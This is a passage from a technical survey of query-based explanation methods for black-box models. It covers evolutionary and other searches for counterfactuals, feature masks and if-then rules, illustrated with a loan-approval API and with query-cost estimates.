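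A counterfactual assumes that the other inputs stay the same, but in real life changing one input often changes others. The loan API approves our applicant if their income rises from 30 to 39. But if they get the raise by changing employer, their years in the job drop from 3 to 0, and the API refuses them again with a score of 0.38. They would then need an income above 44. Turning a counterfactual into advice therefore requires knowing how the inputs affect each other in real life, which the API doesn't return.

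### What "smallest" means

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues look for the input *x* that solves

$$\min_{x}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x)-y'\big)^2+d(x_0,x),$$

where *f* is the model, $x_0$ is the original input, *y*′ is the desired score and *d* is a distance. The weight λ sets how much it costs to miss the desired score. In practice they solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough.

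Suppose we divide the change in each loan input by that input's range, average the three results to get the distance, and set the desired score to 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the best candidate is the unchanged applicant, because any change would add more distance than it would remove from the weighted penalty for missing the target. With λ = 10, the best candidate has a debt of 8.1 and a score of 0.494, just short of the target. Larger values of λ bring the score closer to 0.5. Wachter and colleagues used a gradient-based optimiser, which needed access to the model's internals. But the expression contains only outputs and distances, so a derivative-free search can minimise it too.

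The answer depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues add up absolute changes, which tends to leave most features untouched. In the loan API, paying off debt raises the score most for each unit of distance, so the nearest approved application has a debt just under 8 and the same income and years as before. If we added up squared changes instead, several small changes would give a shorter distance than one large one. The nearest approved application would then have an income of 33.1, a debt of 9.8 and three more months in the job, which is harder to follow as advice.

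Scaling matters as much in deciding which change is smallest. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a value and the median. Dividing by the range is simpler, but one extreme value can distort it. If one applicant in the records earned a million, the income range would grow tenfold, and changing income to 39 would then count as a smaller change than changing debt to 7.5.

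They showed the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they asked what changes to these inputs would produce an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, and with race restricted to its two valid codes, the answers included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, though the students' real averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7. When they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the grade averages stayed between 2.6 and 3.5. Every answer for a black student also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the model treats that student differently because of race. An answer that left race unchanged would not have been evidence that race made no difference, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs an output depends on.

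### Five aims and how MOC measures them

*counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package that includes MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), an evolutionary method from 2020. The paper lists the properties a good counterfactual should have. *Validity* means that the model gives the desired output. *Proximity* means that the counterfactual is close to the original input, and *sparsity* that it changes few features. Plausibility, as before, is resemblance to real inputs. *Actionability* means that the counterfactual does not change features that nobody can change, such as country of birth, and keeps other changes within an achievable range. The paper also lists causality, which would cover the applicant who changes employer, but most methods ignore it because the causal relations are rarely known.

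MOC turns four of these aims into numbers to minimise. For a candidate *x* with *p* features and a range *Y*′ of desired outputs, they are

$$o_{\text{valid}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(x)\in Y'\\ \min_{y'\in Y'}|f(x)-y'| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad o_{\text{prox}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j,$$

$$o_{\text{sparse}}=\text{number of features with } x_j\neq x_{0,j},\qquad o_{\text{plaus}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,d\big(x,x^{[i]}\big).$$

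For a numerical feature, $\delta_j$ is the change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if the category changes and 0 otherwise. The inputs $x^{[1]},\dots,x^{[k]}$ are the real records closest to the candidate, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The distance $d$ is the same average as in $o_{\text{prox}}$. The user sets actionability by fixing some features and limiting the range of others, so it has no formula.

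For the applicant with a debt of 7.5 instead of 12, validity is 0, proximity is (4.5/60)/3 = 0.025 and sparsity is 1. If the closest real record has an income of 32, a debt of 8 and 4 years in the job, plausibility is 0.026. Each candidate needs only one query, to compute validity. The ranges and the real records have to come from a dataset, which an API does not supply. An outsider may have to use public statistics or records from a similar lender, and the plausibility figure is only as reliable as that substitute.

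MOC searches with a genetic algorithm that has a few additions. It can start from random inputs, real records, or inputs that differ from the original mostly in influential features. To find those features, it varies each one alone and records how much the output changes, which takes extra queries. After each round of recombination and mutation, it resets some features to their original values, because random variation would otherwise change nearly all of them. It stops after a set number of generations or when the front stops improving.

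### Combining the aims

A weighted sum multiplies each aim by a weight and adds the results, which gives the search a single number to minimise. Choosing the weights is mostly guesswork, and some good compromises can't be found with any weights. Suppose three approvals change one, two and three features, at distances of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. None of them beats another on both aims. The two-feature approval has a lower sum than the one-feature approval only if an extra feature adds less to the sum than 0.02 of distance does, and a lower sum than the three-feature approval only if an extra feature adds more than 0.06 of distance does. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the two-feature approval.

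Pareto ranking, which MOC uses, needs no weights. It keeps all three of those approvals and leaves the choice to the user. However, it treats validity as only one of four aims. The unchanged applicant is always on the Pareto front, because no other candidate can match a distance of zero. The applicant with a debt of 10 is refused with a score of 0.40 but is also on the front, because every candidate with a better score is farther from the original. MOC can optionally penalize candidates that miss the target by more than a chosen margin.

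A *lexicographic* search compares candidates on one aim at a time, in a fixed order of priority, and moves on to the next aim only if they are tied. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, built such a search by replacing MOC's Pareto-based selection. They put validity first and plausibility last, and tried both orders of proximity and sparsity in between. They treated differences of 0.01 or less as ties.

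A comparison of the lexicographic search with MOC, which uses Pareto ranking, covered 15 settings that combined three kinds of model with five datasets on income, reoffending, diabetes and credit. About 94% of the counterfactuals from the lexicographic search were valid, against 45% of those from Pareto ranking. These figures are not directly comparable, because the lexicographic search returned one counterfactual per input, while Pareto ranking returned about 70. The user can discard the invalid ones without making any further queries, which would leave about 30 on average. A fairer measure would be the share of inputs for which each method found at least one valid counterfactual.

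Comparing the answers directly doesn't show which method is better either, because each method did better on the criterion it optimises. When Doyle-Finch and Freitas judged pairs of answers by Pareto dominance, neither answer dominated in about 90% of cases, and MOC's answer dominated in nearly all the rest. When they judged by priority order, the lexicographic search's answer was better more than 80% of the time. MOC's answers were also closer to the original on average (0.042 against about 0.06), but that average includes the invalid ones, which can stay close because they don't have to change the output.

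The tolerance of 0.01 can make an invalid candidate rank above a valid one. On the loan API, a debt of 8.1 gets a score of 0.495, a refusal, while an income of 33 with a debt of 9 gets an approval. The refused candidate misses the target by only 0.005, so the two tie on validity. They also tie on distance, at 0.022 and 0.027. The refused candidate then ranks higher because it changes one feature instead of two. Such near misses probably account for many of the invalid answers. For random forests on the diabetes data, 15% of the answers from the version that put proximity second were invalid, but they missed by less than 0.01 on average. Setting the tolerance for validity to zero would be an easy fix.

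#### Does exceeding the advice still work?

Suppose the explanation recommends a salary of £50,000 and the applicant finds a job that pays £55,000. The applicant would expect approval, but a complex model might approve the lower salary and refuse the higher one. Doyle-Finch and Freitas therefore added a test that moves each number changed by the counterfactual further in the same direction, in about ten equal steps, up to the most extreme value in the training data. The test queries the model at each step and stops at the first failure. The *resilience* of that feature is the share of steps that succeed, and the counterfactual's resilience *R* is the average over the changed numbers. A valid candidate then gets −*R* instead of 0 as its validity figure, so the search favours advice that people can safely exceed.

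On the loan API, every counterfactual passes this test because more income and less debt always help. On the 15 settings, adding the test raised the share of valid answers from 89% to 98% for the lexicographic search, but only from 45% to 46% for Pareto ranking. Part of the gain may come from the tolerance, because a fully resilient candidate now scores −1 and a near miss can no longer tie with it.

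The test takes about ten more queries for every number a valid candidate changes, and Doyle-Finch and Freitas gave the versions equal numbers of generations, not queries. With a paid API, it makes sense to run the test only on the final few candidates. The test also changes only one feature at a time, so it doesn't cover an applicant who exceeds the advice on both income and debt.

### GeCo step by step

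*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) presents a genetic algorithm based on the idea that a good counterfactual changes only a few features. The algorithm needs the model, a database of real records, and rules from someone who knows the field.

1. The analyst groups features that belong together, such as education and income. GeCo then uses only combinations of their values that occur in the database.
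2. The analyst writes constraints. Gender must stay the same, for example, age can only rise, and a higher degree must add at least four years to a person's age. GeCo removes forbidden values before the search starts. If a rule links two groups, GeCo repairs a candidate that breaks it by changing the second group as well.
3. For each group, GeCo draws 20 values from the database, favouring common ones, and makes 20 candidates that differ from the original in that group alone.
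4. It scores all candidates and keeps the best 100.
5. Mutation gives each of these candidates five new versions for every group it has not yet changed. Crossover takes the best candidate for each set of changed groups and merges it with the best candidate for another set.
6. GeCo selects the best 100 again. It stops if the top five all get the desired output and none of them is new, and otherwise returns to step 5.

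A constraint could handle the applicant who changes employer. If the analyst adds the rule that a raise of more than 5 thousand resets years in the job to 0, GeCo sets years in the job to 0 for the candidate with an income of 39, and the API returns a refusal. GeCo can apply this causal rule, but a person has to supply it.

GeCo gives every candidate a score, and lower is better:

$$\text{score}(x)=\begin{cases} d(x_0,x) & \text{if } f(x)>0.5\\ d(x_0,x)+1+\big(1-f(x)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

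The distance never exceeds 1, so any approved candidate ranks ahead of any refused one. Among refused candidates, the last term favours those closer to approval. For our applicant, without the rule about changing employer, three of the first single-feature changes might be these:

| Change | Distance | API's score | Decision | GeCo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt from 12 to 7.5 | 0.025 | 0.525 | approve | 0.025 |
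| Income from 30 to 39 | 0.030 | 0.525 | approve | 0.030 |
| Years in job from 3 to 5 | 0.033 | 0.401 | refuse | 1.63 |

Crossover helps when no single change is enough, as in the earlier loan search that combined an income of 36 with a debt of 10.

When the API returns only labels, GeCo can rank refused candidates only by how close they are to the original, so the smallest changes rank highest, whether or not they bring a candidate closer to acceptance.

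The distance in these calculations is the average change per feature. GeCo can also weight the number of changed features and the largest single change. When Schleich and Zhang included the number of changed features, GeCo changed exactly one feature for every input in their two main datasets. Some of those single changes can be larger than several small ones combined, so this setting is useful only if the recipient would prefer one big change.

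#### What GeCo's tests showed in 2021

Schleich and Zhang ran GeCo on a single decision tree, using 5,000 inputs from Credit, a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, and Adult, a dataset of incomes from the US census. On Credit, GeCo changed 1.27 features on average, while MACE, which translates the model's code into logic and solves for an answer, changed 3.39. GeCo took under 300 milliseconds per explanation, about 20 times faster than MACE. They had first tried random forests, but MACE needed about 30 minutes per explanation.

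That speed depended on having the model on the same machine. In separate tests with random forests, GeCo explored between 15,300 and 62,800 candidates per explanation, depending on the dataset. At the price assumed earlier, $0.001 a call, one explanation would cost between $15 and $63. At ten calls a second, it would take between 25 and 105 minutes. GeCo's other speed-up is to compute in advance the parts of the model that depend only on unchanged features, which requires the model's code and so can't be done through an API.

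The comparison also included a much simpler search, which picks a feature group at random, tries five values, keeps the best and repeats until the output changes. On Credit it changed 2.98 features on average, which suggests about three rounds and 15 queries per explanation. It failed on 2.4% of the inputs, while GeCo always succeeded. An investigator paying for each call might accept one or two extra changed features to cut the bill about a thousandfold, or might run the simple search 50 times and keep the best result. The experiment did not give the methods equal numbers of queries, so it doesn't show how much of GeCo's advantage comes from evolution.

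Another test used artificial models for which Schleich and Zhang knew the best answer. Each model required between one and 12 features to pass a threshold. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual, and its distance from the original input was close to the smallest possible. However, the search had almost ideal guidance, because a failing candidate's score rose steadily as the candidate approached the best answer. Real models can have long stretches where the score barely changes.

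### CERTIFAI starts from the other side

*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) uses a genetic algorithm that starts from random inputs that already get a different output and moves them closer to the applicant, whereas GeCo starts from the refused applicant and moves outwards until it finds approvals. A candidate's fitness in CERTIFAI is 1/*d*, where *d* is its distance from the applicant, and the algorithm discards any candidate that loses the desired output.

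This suits label-only access because the search only has to rank valid candidates by distance. The loan API approves about 42% of applicants drawn at random from the full ranges, so finding each starting candidate takes two or three queries. But if the desired output is rare, random sampling may use up the query budget before the search begins.

Schleich and Zhang could not obtain CERTIFAI's code, so they wrote their own version and started it from real records with the desired output. It took 5.6 times as long as GeCo and changed 3.15 features on Credit. On Adult it found nothing for 2.1% of the inputs, because the database had no record that both got the desired output and satisfied the constraints. These results come from a competitor's reconstruction, and the choice of starting records may have made them worse. The large number of changed features is less surprising, because a distant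 starting record differs from the original in almost every feature and CERTIFAI's fitness function doesn't reward restoring a feature exactly.

### Alternatives to evolution

If queries are expensive, Bayesian optimisation is a strong alternative. ACE, the label-only method of Guerrero and Rojas, starts with about 30 queries and uses them to estimate the probability of the desired label everywhere else. It then searches for inputs close to the original whose estimated probability is near 0.5, the decision boundary, and increases the penalty for missing that boundary as the search goes on. It also discards candidates as outliers if the data around them are much sparser than around their neighbours.

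In tests on random forests, Guerrero and Rojas explained two inputs from each of eight datasets 100 times. ACE averaged between 54 and 78 queries, depending on the input, while MOC averaged between 220 and 2,269. ACE found a counterfactual in every run, but MOC found none for either input from one dataset. Growing Spheres, which samples inputs in wider and wider shells around the original until one gets a different label, needed at least 1,005 queries and often tens of thousands.

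Fewer queries can mean a larger change. For one input from the diabetes dataset, ACE's counterfactuals were at an average distance of 34 after 71 queries, and those of Growing Spheres at 5.5 after 28,000. These distances are unscaled, so features with large units dominate them. A second set of tests used 100 different inputs per dataset and scaled each feature by its standard deviation:

| Method | Queries, diabetes data | Distance | Queries, blood donation data | Distance |
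|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 72 | 2.46 | 63 | 1.83 |
| MOC | 1,753 | 2.09 | 504 | 1.80 |
| Growing Spheres | 27,463 | 3.20 | 30,633 | 0.65 |

ACE comes close to MOC's distances with a small fraction of the queries. This comparison somewhat disadvantages MOC, which has to build a whole front of solutions while ACE looks for only one. But ACE does not always find the smallest change. On the blood donation data, its change was almost three times as large as that of Growing Spheres. With a label-only API, it is sensible to run ACE first and use any remaining queries to move its answer closer to the original input.

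de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, took a more systematic approach. Their method divides each feature into a grid of values and searches the combinations by *branch and bound*, which skips any group of combinations that cannot contain a solution. Suppose an applicant owes 60 thousand and cannot pay any of it off. Even an income of 100 and 20 years in the job bring income − 2·debt + 2·years only to 20, and approval requires more than 20. The search can therefore skip every combination with that debt. Limiting the number of changes helps as well. With 21 features and nine alternative values for each, there are 10²¹ combinations in total, but fewer than a million change three features or fewer.

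Skipping a group safely requires the highest score that any combination in it could reach. P2CE estimates this score from SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. Because the estimates are approximate, P2CE can miss solutions. With exact estimates, it would find the complete Pareto front on the grid, which no evolutionary method guarantees.

With three aims, P2CE took 0.5 to 9.3 seconds per explanation on three datasets and two kinds of model. A genetic version of DiCE, a popular counterfactual method, took 0.2 to 1 second but found worse trade-offs in every case. Between 20% and 93% of DiCE's answers were outliers, compared with 1% to 11% of P2CE's. In one example, DiCE recommended working 97 hours a week. But de Oliveira and colleagues ran the models locally. They name the SHAP software only for their single-aim tests, where it read the models' internals. Some SHAP software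 uses only queries, but it needs many of them, so P2CE's running times are a poor guide to how long it would take through an API.

Evolutionary search is therefore hard to justify when the investigator is limited to fewer than a hundred queries or has the model on their own machine. It is most useful when they have only API access, can make thousands of queries, and want several different answers that satisfy complicated rules. None of these methods can prove through an API that no smaller change exists, and a second run or a retrained model may give a different answer.

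### When a small change explains nothing

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change that alters a classification also fits the definition of a counterfactual. A search that looks only for small changes can therefore produce either.

Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this with CERTIFAI on images of handwritten digits, using a network that classified 99.46% of test images correctly. The search treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature and ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 30,000, requiring up to 30 million queries. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals, but the network classified them as different digits. Such a pair shows a developer that the network is easy to fool, but doesn't reveal how the network recognizes a 7. Sharma and colleagues also used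 the average distance to a counterfactual as a measure of robustness. However, a weak search finds only distant counterfactuals, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

A tiny change can still be a good explanation. An applicant with a debt of 8.1 thousand has to pay off only slightly more than 0.1 thousand to get an approval. The applicant can understand and make that change, and debt is reasonable for a lender to consider. The changes to the digit images are poor explanations because people cannot see them and they have nothing to do with what distinguishes one digit from another. Adversarial methods also tend to change many features slightly, so rewarding sparsity helps with tabular data. The resilience test also helps, by exposing approvals that hold only within a narrow range of values.

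Plausibility constraints are the more general response. MOC favours candidates close to real records, GeCo restricts grouped features to combinations that occur in the data, and ACE and P2CE reject outliers. These constraints exclude many absurd answers, but a plausible answer can still be useless. For one person in the Adult data, P2CE returned three counterfactuals, none of them outliers, but all three required the person to get married, which only an actionability rule can exclude.

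For images, closeness to real data can fail completely as a measure of plausibility. An adversarial image is almost identical to the real image it was made from, so MOC's formula would rate it as highly plausible. The search therefore has to be limited to changes that look natural. ACE does this in part by starting from images built from the main patterns of variation in real digits. When Guerrero and Rojas used it to turn an 8 into a 9, it took 59 queries and opened the lower loop of the 8, a change people would recognise. This is a single example, and the model had only two digits to choose from.

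Ceylan, Tabin and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with time series in *EvoMorph*. Their models estimate heart rate, breathing rate or blood oxygen from the pulse signal that a wearable device records by shining light on the skin. Shifting such a signal slightly in time creates a large point-by-point difference, even though the shape stays the same. Adding a few sharp spikes creates only a small difference, even though no body would produce them.

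EvoMorph therefore compares signals by five properties: amplitude, dominant frequency, the share of time spent at high values, trend and steepness. The user marks each property as one to preserve or one to change. With $\Delta_j$ as the relative change in property *j* and $w_j$ as its weight, the search minimises

$$O_{\text{morph}}=\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j,\qquad \ell_j=\begin{cases}|\Delta_j| & \text{if the user wants to preserve property } j\\ \max(0,\;\tau_j-|\Delta_j|) & \text{if the user wants to change it,}\end{cases}$$

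where $\tau_j$ is the smallest change that counts. For a pulse of 72 beats a minute and a $\tau_j$ of 10%, the penalty on frequency disappears once the pulse reaches about 79 or falls to about 65. Two further objectives penalise steep jumps and predictions outside the desired range, and Pareto ranking combines all three.

How the search varies candidates matters just as much. EvoMorph's crossover fades one signal gradually into another along a cosine curve, which avoids the sudden step that ordinary crossover leaves when it cuts two signals and joins the pieces. Its mutation does the same with a real signal from the training data, after removing noise, so new candidates inherit realistic shapes.

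EvoMorph's experiments give limited evidence about what alters an output, because Ceylan and colleagues set the desired range around each signal's true value. If the model's original prediction was already accurate, the unchanged signal meets that target, and the search looks for different signals that get roughly the same prediction. To explain what would alter the prediction, the user would have to choose a range that excludes it, which the method allows.

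## Finding which parts of an input mattered

A counterfactual search changes the values of an input until the output changes. To learn which parts of the input mattered, an investigator can instead remove some parts and see whether the output stays the same. A *mask* records the choice with one bit per part, 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it. The parts may be the features of a loan application, the regions of a photograph or the words of a text. Most models need a complete input, so something has to fill the gaps. The query is therefore

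$$\tilde{x}=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r,$$

where *x* is the original input, *m* is the mask, *r* holds the replacement values and ⊙ multiplies part by part. With 50 regions there are about 10¹⁵ masks, far too many to query them all.

### Parts that suffice and parts that are needed

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home, and one applicant has both. Four queries cover every mask:

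| Guarantor | Home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | approve |
| keep | remove | approve |
| remove | keep | approve |
| remove | remove | refuse |

A set of parts is *sufficient* if keeping only that set preserves the output, and a part is *necessary* if removing it alone changes the output. Here the guarantor and the home are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. An investigator who removed one part at a time would conclude that nothing mattered, while one who looked for the smallest sufficient set would report whichever of the two the search found first. If the lender required both, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

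When the API returns scores, both properties become matters of degree. An investigator can measure how far the score falls when only the selected parts remain (a small fall means they nearly suffice) and how far it falls when only those parts are missing. Researchers call the second measure *comprehensiveness*. A search can use either measure as its fitness, but the investigator has to report which one.

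### Random masks as the baseline

RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in 2018, queries an image model with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel *j* the importance

$$S_j=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot m_i)\,m_{ij}.$$

*N* is the number of masks and *p* is the chance that a mask keeps a pixel. The result estimates the average score over the masks that keep pixel *j*. RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly. Masking every pixel independently would create far more possible masks to sample from, and slight changes to scattered pixels can shift the score sharply, as in adversarial examples. RISE's inventors used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, which would cost $4 and $8 per image at the assumed price of $0.001 a call.

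In the guarantor example, with *p* = 0.5, the guarantor and the home each get an importance of 1. An irrelevant third feature gets 0.75, because three quarters of the masks that keep it still lead to approval, so only differences between the values are informative. Subtracting the average score when the feature is missing gives 0.5 for the guarantor, 0.5 for the home and 0 for the irrelevant feature. But a lender that required both the guarantor and the home would produce the same differences, so the averages show that both features matter but not whether one of them would have been enough.

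Random masks also introduce sampling error. If the masked scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 1,000 masks measure each difference with a standard error of about 0.02, so smaller effects are hard to distinguish from noise. LIME, a popular method from 2016, uses the same kind of queries but fits a weighted linear formula to the scores. Its default for images is 1,000 masks over 50 regions, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

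### Evolving a mask

An evolutionary search looks for one good mask instead of averaging over many. A simple fitness is

$$F(m)=f(\tilde{x})-\lambda\,\frac{|m|}{n},$$

where |*m*| is the number of parts kept, *n* is the total and λ is the price of length. The formula rewards agreement with the original output and penalises long explanations.

*Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2022) presents such a search for images, called E-LIME. It groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into about 100 regions, selects some to keep, blacks out the rest and queries the network with the resulting image. The search also decides how many regions to keep, a number that LIME's user has to set beforehand. E-LIME produced an explanation in under a minute, more than ten times faster than LIME, but, as with GeCo, running time doesn't reliably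 indicate the number of paid calls.

For a photograph of a tench, the evolved mask kept the fish's red eye and most of its body but dropped the front fin. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fin may not help to distinguish a tench from other fish. The mask doesn't establish this, because the fin could be useful evidence that the network doesn't need when the eye and body are visible. Testing it would take a search for necessary parts. They also report that the masks can raise the network's confidence above its level for the full photograph. A search for high scores should do this, since it can hide whatever counted against the class, but it means that a mask that scores 0.95 doesn't fully explain an original score of 0.80.

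A Pareto front keeps the best mask of each size, so there is no need to choose λ. The same group published a multi-objective version in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. *Model-agnostic local explanation* presents another, MOGAE, for spotting diseases in photographs of citrus leaves. MOGAE uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for Pareto ranking, with mutations designed to make masks denser or sparser.

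Clever search may not beat random search at this task. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared several methods on six text classification datasets. Only one, which runs several local searches in parallel, consistently beat random search. It improved on the next best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and 17 for comprehensiveness. A fair test of an evolutionary mask search therefore needs both local search and random masks as baselines.

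### Adding up slopes instead of hiding parts

Slopes measured from queries look like a cheaper way to rank features, but they can mislead. An applicant with an income of 100, no debt and 20 years in the job scores 0.999994 on the loan API. All three slopes are almost zero there, although these three values are the reason for the high score. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) attributes the failure of raw slopes to the lack of a reference point that represents missing features. Its method, GEEX, adds up estimated slopes along a straight line from such a baseline *r* to the input:

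$$a_j=(x_j-r_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r+t(x-r)\big)\,dt.$$

For our refused applicant (income 30, debt 12, 3 years) and a baseline of zeros, the exact values are +0.477 for income, −0.382 for debt and +0.095 for years. They add up to 0.191, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.310 and the baseline's 0.119. This property is called *completeness*. GEEX has it only approximately, because it estimates the slopes and uses a limited number of points along the line. With ten points and six queries at each, GEEX would send 60 queries to the loan API. An image has far more slopes to estimate, and GEEX reduces the random error by dividing the features into smaller groups.

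Completeness makes the attributions easy to read as shares of the score, but it doesn't make them reliable predictions of how the output responds to a change. Impossibility theorems show that attributions of this type can do no better than guessing at that response.

### Rules that fix an output

A sufficient set can also be written as an if-then rule, such as "everyone with an income of at most 30 and a debt of at least 22 is refused". In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) argue that such rules suit high-stakes decisions better than counterfactuals. An applicant told to earn more may know someone with the same income who was approved, and conclude that the lender is unfair. A rule gives no advice, but the applicant can be assured that everyone who meets its conditions gets the same answer.

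Their basic algorithm, GeneticRule, builds rules from conditions that hold each feature at or below, or at or above, the applicant's own value.

1. It starts with every rule that has a single condition, which makes six rules for the loan API.
2. Mutation makes three longer versions of each rule by adding a random condition. Crossover makes two new rules from each pair by drawing conditions from both.
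3. It looks for exceptions in a database of real records and then among 1,000 random inputs. A rule with no known exceptions always ranks above one that has some, and among rules with no known exceptions, shorter ones rank higher.
4. It keeps the best 50 rules, and stops when the top five have no known exceptions and none of them is new.

Testing a rule on random inputs can miss its exceptions. For example, the loan API refuses an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 22 and 3 years in the job. The rule about income and debt quoted above fails for people with a similar income and debt but almost 20 years in the job. They make up only 0.04% of the applicants the rule covers, so 1,000 random draws from that group have about a two in three chance of missing all of them.

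GeneticRuleCF therefore adds a counterfactual search, using GeCo, the genetic algorithm from the previous section, to look for an approved applicant who still satisfies the rule. GeCo can follow the rising score to someone with the same income and debt but 18 years in the job. This exception also shows how to repair the rule. A rule without exceptions must exclude every counterfactual, and this one differs from the applicant only in years, so any valid rule has to limit years. Adding "at most 3 years in the job" leaves no exceptions. But the rule is narrower than it could be, because conditions can use only the applicant's own values. The API refuses everyone with that debt and those years in the job whose income is at most 58.

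Geng and colleagues explained 10,000 decisions on each of three datasets and 100 on a fourth. On credit card data, 37.6% of GeneticRule's rules had exceptions, while none of GeneticRuleCF's did. On two datasets with neural networks, 9% and 16% of GeneticRuleCF's rules had exceptions. On census data, 87% of the rules from Anchor, a well-known earlier method, had exceptions. Anchor aims only for rules that hold with high probability, so many of its rules would have exceptions even when it worked as intended. The test also relied on GeCo to find the exceptions, and GeCo may have missed some. A better test used 1,000 artificial models that were themselves rules with two to eight conditions, and GeneticRuleCF recovered the exact rule every time.

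These methods need many API queries. A full population of 50 produces up to 2,600 new rules per generation, and testing each on 1,000 fresh inputs could take 2.6 million queries. GeneticRuleCF also runs GeCo repeatedly, and each run takes thousands of queries.

#### Limiting length and accepting some error

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, put the limit on length instead of on exceptions. Their method turns each input into yes-or-no features and looks for a set *S* of at most *k* features with the lowest error,

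$$\epsilon(S)=P\big[f(z)\neq f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big],$$

which is the chance that a random input *z* gets a different output although it agrees with *x* on every feature in *S*. For the applicant with a debt of 22 and a limit of two conditions, the rule about income and debt would be an excellent answer, with an error of 0.04%. GeneticRuleCF would reject the same rule. A recipient who wants a short explanation will probably prefer it, while one who needs a guarantee can't rely on it.

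A constraint solver, a program that searches combinations systematically and can prove that none is better, finds the rule that best fits the stored answers to one batch of random queries. To get within ε of the best possible rule with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to make

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[k\ln d+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

queries, where *d* is the number of yes-or-no features. For *k* = 5, *d* = 60 and δ = 0.05, getting within 0.05 takes about 19,300 queries. The experiments used 1,000, for which the formula guarantees only 0.22. The guarantee also covers the average error over many explained inputs and not each single explanation.

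With at most five features, the average error was below 20% on 20 of 25 datasets. The method beat Anchor on all 25, partly because Anchor's rules sometimes predicted a different output from the one they were meant to explain. The test inputs were also unrealistic. Koriche and colleagues split each attribute into three ranges, gave each range its own yes-or-no feature, and set these features at random, so the same person could be in two income ranges at once, or in none. For a dataset with four attributes, only about 2% of such inputs describe a possible case, so the measured errors are weak evidence of the errors on real cases.

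A set of features also doesn't show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extend the approach to short weighted sums, which can show, for example, that a low debt ratio reduced an applicant's interest rate while a short credit history raised it.

### Words and sentences

When a language model is reached through an API, the price of each query limits how finely an investigator can divide the input. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain* (2025) states that LIME and SHAP need 100 to 1,000 calls to explain each classification. One remedy is to use larger parts. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences by deleting whole sentences, though it still allows up to 1,000 altered prompts. If the model returns free text, the investigator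 also has to turn each answer into a number, for example by measuring how similar it is to the answer to the unaltered prompt.

Another remedy is to query a cheaper model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) first checks statistically whether a small model behaves enough like the expensive one, then computes LIME or SHAP explanations on the small model. This cut costs by 88.2% while keeping fidelity above 90%.

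An investigator with many texts to explain can pay for the search once. Hwang, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, trained a small network, the selector, to choose the important words. For each training text, the selector gives every word a probability of being kept and draws eight masks from these probabilities. Each removed word becomes "the". The language model classifies the eight altered texts, and the selector's weights θ move against the estimated slope

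$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell+\lambda|m|)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m)\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss on the altered text and $p_\theta(m)$ is the probability of drawing that mask. This estimator, known as REINFORCE, needs derivatives of the selector but only answers from the language model. It resembles natural evolution strategies, which also weight random trials by their results.

Using eight masks over 40 passes through the training data takes 320 queries per training text. For 1,000 texts, that would be 320,000 calls, or $320 at the assumed price. After training, the selector chooses the words in a new text without any queries. LIME, at 1,000 calls per explanation, would use more calls in total after 320 explanations.

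The language model classified 85.9% of film reviews correctly from the full text, 73.3% from the 10% of words that the selector kept, and 49.6% from the words that LIME chose, which is no better than guessing. But the selector was trained on the reviews' true labels as well as the model's answers. If the model wrongly classifies a positive review as negative, the selector still learns to pick words that make the review look positive, and those words don't explain the mistake. High accuracy from the selected words is therefore weak evidence that the model's decisions depended on them.

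Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, add a graph of linguistic structure so that the selector tends to choose words that belong together. The method also uses REINFORCE and needs no search for each new text, so it makes most of its queries during training. It reached 82.9% accuracy on film reviews and outperformed even methods that could read the language model's gradients. The 82.9% is comparable with the earlier 73.3% only if both selectors kept the same share of words.

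### What should replace a removed part

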